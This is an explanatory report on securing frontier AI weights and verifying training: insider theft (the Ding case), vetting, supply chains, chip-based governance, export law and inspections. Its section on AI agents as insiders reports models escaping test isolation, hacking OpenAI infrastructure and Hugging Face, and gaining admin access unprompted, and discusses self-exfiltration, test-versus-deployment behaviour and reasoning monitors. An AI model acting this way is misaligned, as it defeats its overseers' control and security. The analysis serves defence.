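The best documented insider at an AI developer is Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who is almost certainly the man Thiergart mentioned. According to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages containing trade secrets about Google's AI supercomputing to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. There is no sign that he took any model's weights. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

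The copying therefore seems to have gone unnoticed for about 19 months. A limit on outgoing data would not have helped, because 2,000 pages of plain text take less than a minute to send even at one megabit a second. Google would have had a better chance of catching him by looking for unusual uploads or asking about his outside jobs.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge upheld the theft convictions but overturned those for espionage because he found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay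 almost $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). He is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on his company and on four entities linked to the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus.

The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it succeeded, which should worry operators. A single case can't show how common such thefts are, and courts only try people who get caught. But a better prepared insider would presumably have been harder to notice.

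### Vetting and the two-person rule

Thiergart and colleagues divide jobs into five sensitivity levels by how much access they give to protected models and critical systems. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

| Level | What the company checks or demands |
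|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Basic background checks, a confidentiality agreement, periodic checks of criminal records and accounts |
| SenL-3 | Also reports of foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees, and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Also intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems, and restrictions after leaving the company |

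Suppliers' technicians and even SenL-4 staff need an escort in the most protected rooms, and the company has to log everything they do there. At a site where hardware fails every day, the company must therefore either vet many technicians to the highest level or pay many escorts.

The two-person rule applies to commands as well as access to rooms. Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them so that neither can act alone.

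If one employee in 500 would help a thief, the chance that both members of a randomly chosen pair would help is one in 250,000. A state can raise that chance by recruiting several people on the same team, so NIST advises companies to consider rotating the pairs. Pairing also depends on the second person understanding what the first is doing, and an engineer who approves forty requests a day from a trusted colleague may stop reading them.

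Thiergart and colleagues consider these levels the strongest practical substitute for government clearances available to a private company. One of their main open questions is whether the levels are strong enough for SL5. A company can use only sources that private employers may lawfully consult, so an intelligence agency may know something about a candidate that the company can't find out. The company also can't simply apply for clearances. RAND explains that a US clearance requires an agency to sponsor the applicant, who must need classified information for official duties, and most AI research isn't classified.

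Classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, and new laws are possible ways round this. As a first step, a US presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting", according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Government help would probably catch some people whom a company would miss. Operators would still need the other controls, since Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance when he copied the National Security Agency's files.

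### What vetting costs

Thorough vetting means asking employees about their debts, families and foreign friends, and watching them at work for years. State privacy laws limit this. In California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it is about. But without the report, a candidate may have no way to correct a mistake that loses them the job.

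Foreign researchers stand to lose the most from access restrictions. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

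Just Security recommends basing the depth of vetting on a person's access, and judging people by their conduct and contacts rather than their nationality. Most staff would need little more than a check of their status and of official lists, while the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face much closer scrutiny. This is fairer than a ban based on nationality and would keep more good researchers. It would still burden some researchers more than others, because someone with parents in China will have more foreign contacts and travel to explain than a colleague whose parents live in the United States.

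Monitoring could also discourage whistleblowers. Software that detects an employee collecting documents for a competitor will also detect one collecting evidence for a regulator, and the same managers may receive both alerts. An employee who expects this may keep quiet, and outsiders trying to verify what a company is training would lose a source. There is little public evidence on how strong this effect is at AI companies. A sensible precaution would be to give staff a channel that the security team can't monitor for contacting a regulator or an independent board, and to have someone outside management review any punishment that follows a report.

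### Do a cloud company's employees count?

Many of the people who have physical access to the machines holding a developer's model weights work for another company. This led to a public dispute about Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which since May 2025 has excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it is meant to protect against.

A critic argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting its commitment to provide strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The critic said that if a senior executive at one of these companies approved, the company's spies could have almost unlimited physical access to machines with copies of the weights. The commitment made an exception for insiders, but the critic thought this exception didn't apply because any normal reader would take "insiders" to mean people who work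 for Anthropic.

Anthropic answered that it applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, and that the May 2025 change had put the critic's scenario outside the standard. Its policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. One Anthropic employee thought this naturally included authorised staff at partner companies, and said Anthropic would have more such staff than its partners. The critic replied that few people at a cloud company are authorised to see the weights, but thousands may be able to access the machines. The employee conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves. He said he didn't know why the policy was worded differently and would push for a clearer version.

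The critic has the better argument about the wording, because a reader promised protection against corporate spies is unlikely to guess that the promise leaves out those with the easiest access. The practical danger seems smaller, since stealing from a customer would be a serious crime and could ruin a cloud business. The critic estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A state bribing a technician is a more plausible threat, which ASL-3 excludes from its protections on either reading.

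The SL5 draft mostly avoids this problem, because its rules on who may enter a room depend on a person's sensitivity level, not their employer. A developer that rents its computers would have to write those rules into the contract and check that the cloud company follows them.

### Parts and software from outside

Thiergart and colleagues want operators to keep a list of suppliers ranked by how much damage each could do, assess them continuously, and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, the operator would test a sample to see whether the security features work, for example whether the chips reject unsigned firmware. It would also inspect critical hardware with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards.

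Sampling is good at finding a fault that affects a whole batch but poor at finding a few altered parts. If somebody had tampered with ten of the roughly 300,000 accelerators at Abilene, a random sample of 300 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. For an even chance, the operator would need to test about 20,000. Even then, the test would be far from certain to reveal the change in a chip with billions of transistors. An attacker who alters the design before manufacture could put the same flaw into every chip, so comparing the chips with each other would not reveal it.

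Buying from several suppliers works well for the paired encryption devices on the lines between sites, because an attacker has to defeat both. Running accelerators from two makers side by side protects the weights less well, because a flaw in either could be enough to expose them. A second maker is still useful if the first one's products turn out to be compromised or stop arriving. But switching is slow, because few companies make accelerators suitable for frontier training and developers write much of their software for one kind of chip. The draft asks for supplier diversity only where it is feasible.

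Custody means knowing who held a part at every point between the factory and the rack. An operator can seal crates, record each handover and compare serial numbers on arrival. It can also check each accelerator's identity using a secret key that the manufacturer built in, which should reveal a swapped chip. A modified genuine chip might still pass, as might a good chip on a tampered circuit board. Custody records also begin at the factory gate, so they cannot reveal tampering inside the factory. The SL5 draft says much more about testing parts than about transporting them. Transport seems to deserve more attention, given how many truckloads of AI equipment have disappeared since 2025.

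Software arrives more often than hardware and from more places. Guo and Tomlinson describe a December 2022 attack in which someone planted a malicious component in the supply chain of PyTorch, a free software library widely used to train models. Signatures help to show that nobody changed a program after its publisher released it, but an attacker with access to the publisher's systems could have changed it before then. An operator therefore also has to test updates before they reach machines that hold weights.

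### AI agents with real access

Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders because developers give them logins, let them read and change code, and leave them to work for hours without supervision. Thiergart and colleagues worry more specifically that a misaligned model (one with aims its developer didn't intend) or one that an attacker has taken over might sabotage research or copy its own weights out, which they call a distinct form of insider threat.

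Many measures against human insiders work less well on AI agents. An agent has no criminal record or bank account to check, and the prospect of prison doesn't deter it. A safety test is the closest equivalent to an interview, but a model may behave differently in a test than at work. The two-person rule is also weaker when both approvers are copies of one model, because they share the same flaws and may make the same bad decision. A different model or a human is a better second approver.

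In other ways, agents are easier to supervise than people. A company can record everything an agent does without the same privacy objections, repeat a suspicious task to see what happens, and withdraw the agent's access instantly. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a human give final approval to critical actions. This works for rare decisions, such as moving model weights, but nobody can properly check the thousands of small steps a group of agents takes each day.

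In July 2026 OpenAI found out that its own agents could reach systems they weren't meant to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in an internal test of hacking ability got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. Agents eventually gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters without any human directing them to. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products.

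The models were working on difficult hacking tasks with fewer safeguards than the versions OpenAI gives customers. The company later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would do this in everyday work. It is much better evidence that a developer's isolation can fail against its own models, which matters more to a site that relies on that isolation. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing.

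OpenAI missed early signs, as a company might with a human insider. One team saw an agent getting online without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant this was. The company had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight before making the estimate.

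The SL5 draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned AI. Thiergart and colleagues expect the defences against states to cover much of the danger, and later versions will probably address it more directly. Signed code and a limit on outgoing data work the same way whether the thief is a person or a model. But the draft assigns sensitivity levels to jobs without specifying what level an AI agent doing such a job should have, or whether an agent's approval can count under the two-person rule.

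OpenAI now requires the reasoning of its more capable models to be monitored whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. How much an agent could do in that time depends partly on the building's other defences. If outgoing data is limited to one megabit a second, an agent could send out about 225 megabytes in half an hour, or roughly 1/9,000 of a trillion-parameter model.

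## What can the chips themselves protect, prove or limit?

Guards, vetting and two-person rules depend on people the operator chooses. A developer that rents its machines can't choose these people, and a foreign government has little reason to trust them. Features inside the accelerators could reduce this dependence. They can protect weights from the machine's owner, prove to an outsider what a chip is and which software it is running, or limit what the chip can do.

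Chip makers already sell features that protect and prove, largely because cloud customers want them. Features that limit use are mostly proposals, and the demand for them comes from governments. Policy researchers use the term "hardware-enabled governance" for features in or attached to chips that show, record or limit how people use the chips.

### Hiding the weights from the machine's owner

Encryption easily protects weights on a disk or in a cable, but a processor normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a large model. A trusted execution environment instead decrypts the weights only inside a protected area of the processor, an approach the industry calls confidential computing.

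Thiergart and colleagues describe how this should work at SL5. The developer sends the weights encrypted, and they pass through the host (the ordinary server the accelerator is attached to), which cannot read them. Only the accelerator decrypts the weights, and it encrypts its results before passing them to the host. An administrator with full control of the server would then see only encrypted data. The SL5 draft also requires encryption on the links between accelerators.

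Current products fall short of this. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, so the developer must also trust that processor and its maker. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does not rely on the main processor and lets the accelerator control access to its own memory. It also checks the sequence of tasks, because operations that are harmless individually could leak data in combination. Alternatively, a developer could run only larger blocks of code that someone has verified as a whole. This needs no help from the chip maker but complicates the developer's software.

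### How a chip identifies itself

Before sending its weights, a developer needs to know that the machine at the other end is a genuine accelerator with its protections switched on. The chip can show this through attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. The details differ between makers, but a typical exchange has five steps:

1. At the factory, the maker gives each chip a secret identity key that never leaves it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the chip can produce one.
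2. When the chip starts up, it calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of firmware before running it. It stores these measurements where later software can't overwrite them.
3. The developer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the measurements. The number shows that the report is fresh and not a copy of an old one.
4. The developer checks the signature against the maker's certificate, makes sure the maker hasn't withdrawn that certificate, and compares the measurements with a list of approved versions.
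5. If everything matches, the developer's key server releases the key to the weights in a form that only this chip can read. If anything is wrong, the site is left with files it can't decrypt.

A regulator could use the same kind of report. It identifies software precisely, because changing a single character of a program completely changes the fingerprint. But it shows only that the software is the approved version, which may still have flaws. An inspector with valid reports from 10,000 chips may know that the chips are genuine and were running a certain training program, but not whether they were training a small translation model or a frontier model, because the same program could train either. To distinguish the two, the program would have to record facts about the run, and the inspector would have to trust the program. The inspector would also get no reports from chips they didn't know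 about.

### What happens when someone opens the case

Thiergart and colleagues point out that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their confidential computing is meant to stop. Academic researchers have confirmed this weakness. A trusted execution environment can therefore hide weights from an owner who works only through software, but it can't be relied on against one who tampers with the machine.

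For a developer that rents its computers, the technology protects well against a cloud company's remote administrators but poorly against its technicians, so escorts and guards are still necessary. The SL5 draft calls for tamper protection around the parts of the accelerator that hold unencrypted data.

The gap matters more for preventing theft than for enforcing rules on training. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, while someone evading rules on training would have to compromise many. A few compromised chips are enough to break rules on fine-tuning or running a model, though only on a small scale.

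To check new chips, they suggest closely examining a random sample of about one finished device in 1,000. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, but a handful would almost certainly go undetected. Imperfect chips can therefore provide fairly good evidence about a very large training run while protecting the weights poorly.

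One proposed remedy is a dedicated secure module for the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts on what AI security most needs. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth.

Banks already keep cryptographic keys in sealed modules that use the keys internally, output only the results and erase the keys if somebody breaks in. Protecting a model this way is much harder. A key is a few dozen bytes long, while a large model's weights fill the memory of several accelerators, so the module would have to contain the accelerators too. Its case would have to let out a lot of heat without giving an intruder a way in. Technicians also couldn't repair the contents on site, which would be a constant problem for a training cluster. The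 idea looks more practical for a few servers running a finished model. The module could then also contain the limit on outgoing data, so that nobody could loosen it without breaking the seal.

### Where is the chip?

US export rules depend on which country a chip is in, so location is the first thing governments want chips to prove. A location check becomes a limit once a government or chip maker acts on the result.

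The usual method of checking a chip's location is to time a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 3,000 km in that time. The message had to go there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take more than 17 milliseconds even over a perfect connection.

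Real connections are slower than this, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight. A late reply proves little, since the chip may be far away or the network may be slow. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that its identity key is still secret. The checker needs trusted servers fairly close to the chip, and can narrow down the chip's location by timing replies to several of them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore.

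The method also doesn't identify who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet without moving any of them. The US Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Chips at an air-gapped site may be where they should be, but they can't respond to a server on the internet, so somebody would have to visit the site or install a trusted server inside it to confirm their location.

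Nvidia already offers location software, called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia described it in December 2025 as an optional service in which customers install a program that reports on the condition of their GPUs. The general release in May 2026 included inventory, health checks and attestation. The service estimates location from data about the servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

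On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software. The records are for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia gave no start date. The tool now covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, about a third of the number of accelerators at Abilene. Because it runs on the customer's own servers, it is best at helping honest customers prove that they follow the rules. A smuggler won't install it, but auditors could investigate chips that never report or suddenly stop reporting. Nvidia also plans to keep checking chips at customers' sites.

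### Meters and licences

A usage meter would count a chip's operations and sign the total. Suppose an international agreement limited any training run to 10²⁶ operations, and each accelerator did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would do 10²⁰ a second and reach the limit after a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

No single meter would show anything unusual, because each chip would have done only 10²¹ operations. An inspector would have to add up the readings and know which chips had worked together. The total would also include the work of serving users, which a counter records in much the same way as training. It therefore gives an upper limit on how much training took place. This is most useful when the total is low, since a busy commercial site would exceed almost any training limit just by serving users.

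A licence that expires would control the chip more directly. The chip would work for, say, 90 days and then stop or slow down unless an authorised body signed a renewal for that chip. A stolen accelerator would become useless within three months without anyone having to find it or send it a command. Licences could also work at an air-gapped site, because staff could carry the renewals in on a drive. But a mistake by the licensing body, or an attack on it, could stop a legitimate site with hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

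### A sealed processor that vouches for a training run

Aarne and Petrie favour a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned their study. Each AI chip would get a second "guarantee processor" inside a secure enclosure that disables the device if somebody tampers with it. Outsiders could use this processor to verify statements about what the AI chip had done and commitments about what it would do.

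The guarantee processors could record which code each chip ran, how many operations it performed and which other chips it exchanged results with. Together they could certify that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, used an approved training program and produced weights with a particular fingerprint. The inspector would get this statement without seeing the weights or the data. Unlike simple meters, the record would show which chips had worked on the same run.

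The guarantee processor could also enforce a rule, for example by blocking a run from continuing until the developer had completed a required safety test. The design is "flexible" because governments could agree on new rules later and load them onto existing chips. Checks that don't depend on the maker's chips would need separate devices, which inspectors could install.

Aarne and Petrie expect that the first versions will be improvised and that rival states will not be able to trust them fully. They think a basic system could grow fairly quickly and, given enough time, provide much stronger assurance. The processor and its software may be the easier part, because open-source security projects such as OpenTitan already offer designs to build on, and experts can check much of the logic mathematically. The whole scheme also depends on physical enclosures, which are much harder to verify.

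The proposals are at very different stages:

| Feature | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trusted execution and attestation on accelerators | Shipping, without protection against physical attack |
| Accelerators that protect their memory without relying on the main processor | Research prototype |
| Secure module for weights | Proposal |
| Location software | Shipping; Nvidia plans to make it compulsory for some customers |
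| Usage meters for governments | Paper |
| Expiring licences for AI accelerators | Paper |
| FlexHEG | Paper, though some components exist |

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to track the advanced chips they send abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to Legis1. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it and two other chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. That was the last approval the plan needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law. On 7 December, however, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) described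 Senator Jim Banks as still urging the Senate to act.

The Chip Security Act doesn't necessarily require anything new inside the chip. The July 2025 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepts periodic on-site audits, certificates from American companies that securely control the chips, or timed messages to a trusted server. Faisal describes the current bill as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. According to Legis1, the House version gives the Commerce Department 180 days to put its main requirements in place. That is far too short to design a new chip, so exporters would have to begin with software, paperwork and site visits.

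Even so, in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account more believable, at least for the software, but doesn't prove that the checks would withstand a well-equipped smuggler.

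### Should anyone be able to disable a chip remotely?

"Kill switches", which would let somebody disable a chip remotely, meet the strongest resistance. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denies that its chips have any and argues that they never should. It says hackers could find and use the same mechanism, and users could not control a flaw built into the hardware. It cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

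This is a good argument against a secret command that can stop any chip at any time. Such a command would be more useful to a saboteur than a truckload of explosives, because it could shut down many sites at once. The argument is weaker against a location check, which only requires the chip to sign a reply. None of the three methods named in the July 2025 draft would switch a chip off, though the draft lets the Secretary of Commerce accept other methods.

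Expiring licences fall in between. They need no backdoor, but whoever issues them can stop the chips by not renewing them. A long renewal period would give operators time to fix a failure, and splitting the signing key among several bodies would make it harder to steal or misuse. Both precautions also weaken the control, since a smuggler could use the chips for longer before the licence expired, and a government that wanted to act quickly would need the other bodies' consent.

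Nvidia distinguishes between hardware controls and software that customers choose to use. Its new requirement blurs that distinction, because neoclouds outside the United States will no longer be free to choose whether to use the software. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg, which described the change as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. But Nvidia told TechRound that the software still gives it no way to control the machines, so it hasn't accepted remote disabling.

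China objects that the issuing state could abuse such features. In July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia publicly denied the allegation soon afterwards (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). There is no public proof of a backdoor in the H20, but a Chinese buyer can't easily rule one out.

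Friendly countries also have reason to worry. A US order that applied only to Anthropic led it to suspend two models worldwide in June. A government that controlled licences in the chips could stop far more models.

Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and note that a similar weakness would be even harder to spot in a physical enclosure. Their remedies include open designs that experts from every side can review, and two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, whose outputs must match before the device will work. The enclosures could also be nested, each made by a different bloc. They think such duplication might raise the extra cost from, say, 5% to 10% of a chip's price, which seems affordable if states really want an agreement.

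They are more cautious about letting one bloc make the guarantee processors for another's chips, because that bloc could build in a flaw that lets it restrict those chips. To prevent abuse of the rules, they discuss requiring several parties to approve each update and keeping a basic set of rules to fall back on. All of this requires rival powers to cooperate closely on hardware when they trust each other least. Two states that can't cooperate that closely might still accept simpler checks, such as inspections with their own equipment.

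Lost sales are a more immediate worry for industry, because foreign buyers may choose other chips if American ones come with tracking. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that location checks could instead let the Commerce Department approve more sales. Without them, it says, the department must either block many legitimate exports or allow large-scale smuggling. The fund also says that timed messages protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That is plausible for a location check alone, which reveals little except roughly where a chip is. A tool that also reports how hard each GPU is working could reveal much more about the customer's business.

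Companies that support the bill also deny that it would hurt exports, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Richard Rudometkin, who runs sales at an American hardware company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin he worries that the new US rules will burden honest customers and end up "vilifying an entire region", but he would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. The industry's fears will look more reasonable if the government adds tracking on top of the existing delays instead of rewarding it with faster licences.

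None of these measures can add a sealed processor to the chips already in use. Many of those chips can be updated with software, but only if their owners cooperate. Aarne and Petrie accept that an agreement would have to deal separately with existing stocks of powerful chips, while probably exempting consumer graphics cards. Older chips make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power as companies build larger sites. If total capacity doubled every year, chips sold before a new requirement would provide only about 6% of it four years later, even if all of them still worked. But those chips could still be enough for a dangerous training run, particularly as better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability.

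## How could inspectors check what is being trained at a declared site?

Accelerators already in use have no sealed processor that can certify what they compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could probably develop one in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until that happens, and even afterwards for states that distrust the chip maker, inspectors need methods that work from outside the chip. In on-site verification, inspectors or devices they install at a data centre check that its activity matches what the operator declared.

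### What an operator would have to prove

A rule might require companies to report large training runs, keep each run under a computing limit, or test models for dangerous abilities. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that governments could start by requiring notice of a run and later require advance approval, as they do for rocket launches.

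Inspectors can fairly easily compare a reported run with the company's records. Proving there were no other large runs is much harder, because the company has to account for nearly all of its chips' time.

To check compliance with a computing limit, inspectors need the number of operations in the training run and a list of the chips that worked together on it. They also need to know whether the run started from an earlier checkpoint. If it did, the total has to include the computing used to produce that checkpoint, because the company benefits from it.

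For a safety test, inspectors need proof that the company tested the same weights it trained and released. They can compare cryptographic fingerprints of the weights if they trust the machine that calculated them. Scher and Thiergart consider this problem nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but doubt that existing chips are secure enough for use between rival states. They also consider the science of testing immature, so a perfectly verified test could still miss a dangerous ability.

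### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check claims about what is being trained. It draws on 18 expert interviews and considers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips used for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; untrusted suppliers; some chips may need replacing |
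| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and look for conflicts with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure, for example, power use, and inspectors check that the declared work adds up | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
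| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it, so a state that distrusts one layer could rely on the others. States could start using the three layers that rely on people after little preparation. They will probably be able to circumvent the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

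However, the layers are less independent than they look. Network taps and sensors both need someone to check that the operator hasn't bypassed them. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if only a few loyal people know about a violation, and as AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people will know what a company is training.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors, five included tamper-proof cameras and three included rerunning declared work.

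### Counting chips and watching the doors

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible each method is and estimated how long it would take to develop. If somebody had started work then, the methods they expected to take under two years could be ready now.

Counting chips is the simplest method. It is highly feasible and would take less than a year to develop. The operator declares its accelerators with their serial numbers, and inspectors check that a random sample of them is present. If 5,000 of 100,000 declared chips were missing, a sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. Inspectors also have to search the halls for chips that the operator left off the list. A count sets an upper limit on how much computing the site can do, but doesn't show what the chips are used for.

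Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to monitor even sites with fairly few chips.

Inspectors install their own sealed cameras and point them at the racks to check that nobody adds, removes or alters chips, or changes the cables connecting them, between visits. The cameras can't show what software is running, and a rack looks the same whether it is training a frontier model or answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart think a low-tech system of registers, visits and cameras is already technically feasible. The main difficulty is persuading a state to let inspectors in.

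Joint monitoring of the gates stops chips from entering or leaving unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart consider it highly feasible, with less than two years of development, and think a site's existing fences and cameras are probably good enough if both sides can monitor them. Hardware fails every day at a frontier site, so inspectors would have the tedious job of matching each broken accelerator that leaves with its replacement. Gate monitoring also can't detect data leaving over a network cable.

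### What carries over from nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors have long used similar methods. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors put seals on containers and equipment so they can tell whether anyone has opened them, though the seals can't prevent this. They also install cameras, compare buildings with the designs the state submitted, and take measurements to check that the declared material is still there.

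Under START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals, American inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant in Russia. A finished missile is too big to leave unnoticed, so the inspectors didn't need to see how the plant built it. Scher and Thiergart cite START's monitoring rules as a precedent for data centres. A single accelerator is much easier to smuggle than a missile, but a large training run needs thousands of them.

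Seals and cameras would work on racks and cables much as they do on nuclear equipment. Checking the building's design may be even more useful at a data centre, because inspectors can estimate how many chips the building can support from its power and cooling. At 72 GPUs and at least 100 kilowatts per rack, 100,000 GPUs need roughly 140 megawatts. An operator that declares 100,000 GPUs but has built cooling for 300 megawatts should have to explain why. Inspectors can also use the design to find every cable that leaves the building.

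Another advantage is that the AI chip supply chain is concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Software leaves far less physical trace than nuclear material. Stealing plutonium reduces the amount in the store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. Enriching uranium can leave particles that inspectors find with swabs much later, but accelerators show no comparable sign of a past training run once the operator has cleared their memory. Inspectors therefore need a trustworthy record made during the run.

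The amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model also keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is largely fixed by physics. The IAEA has long used 8 kilograms as its benchmark for one bomb.

### Recording what enters and leaves

A network recorder could provide such a record. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for the connections between a data centre and the outside world. It would work in three steps:

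1. The device calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of each batch of data entering or leaving, and sends only the fingerprint to the inspectors. The operator keeps the data.
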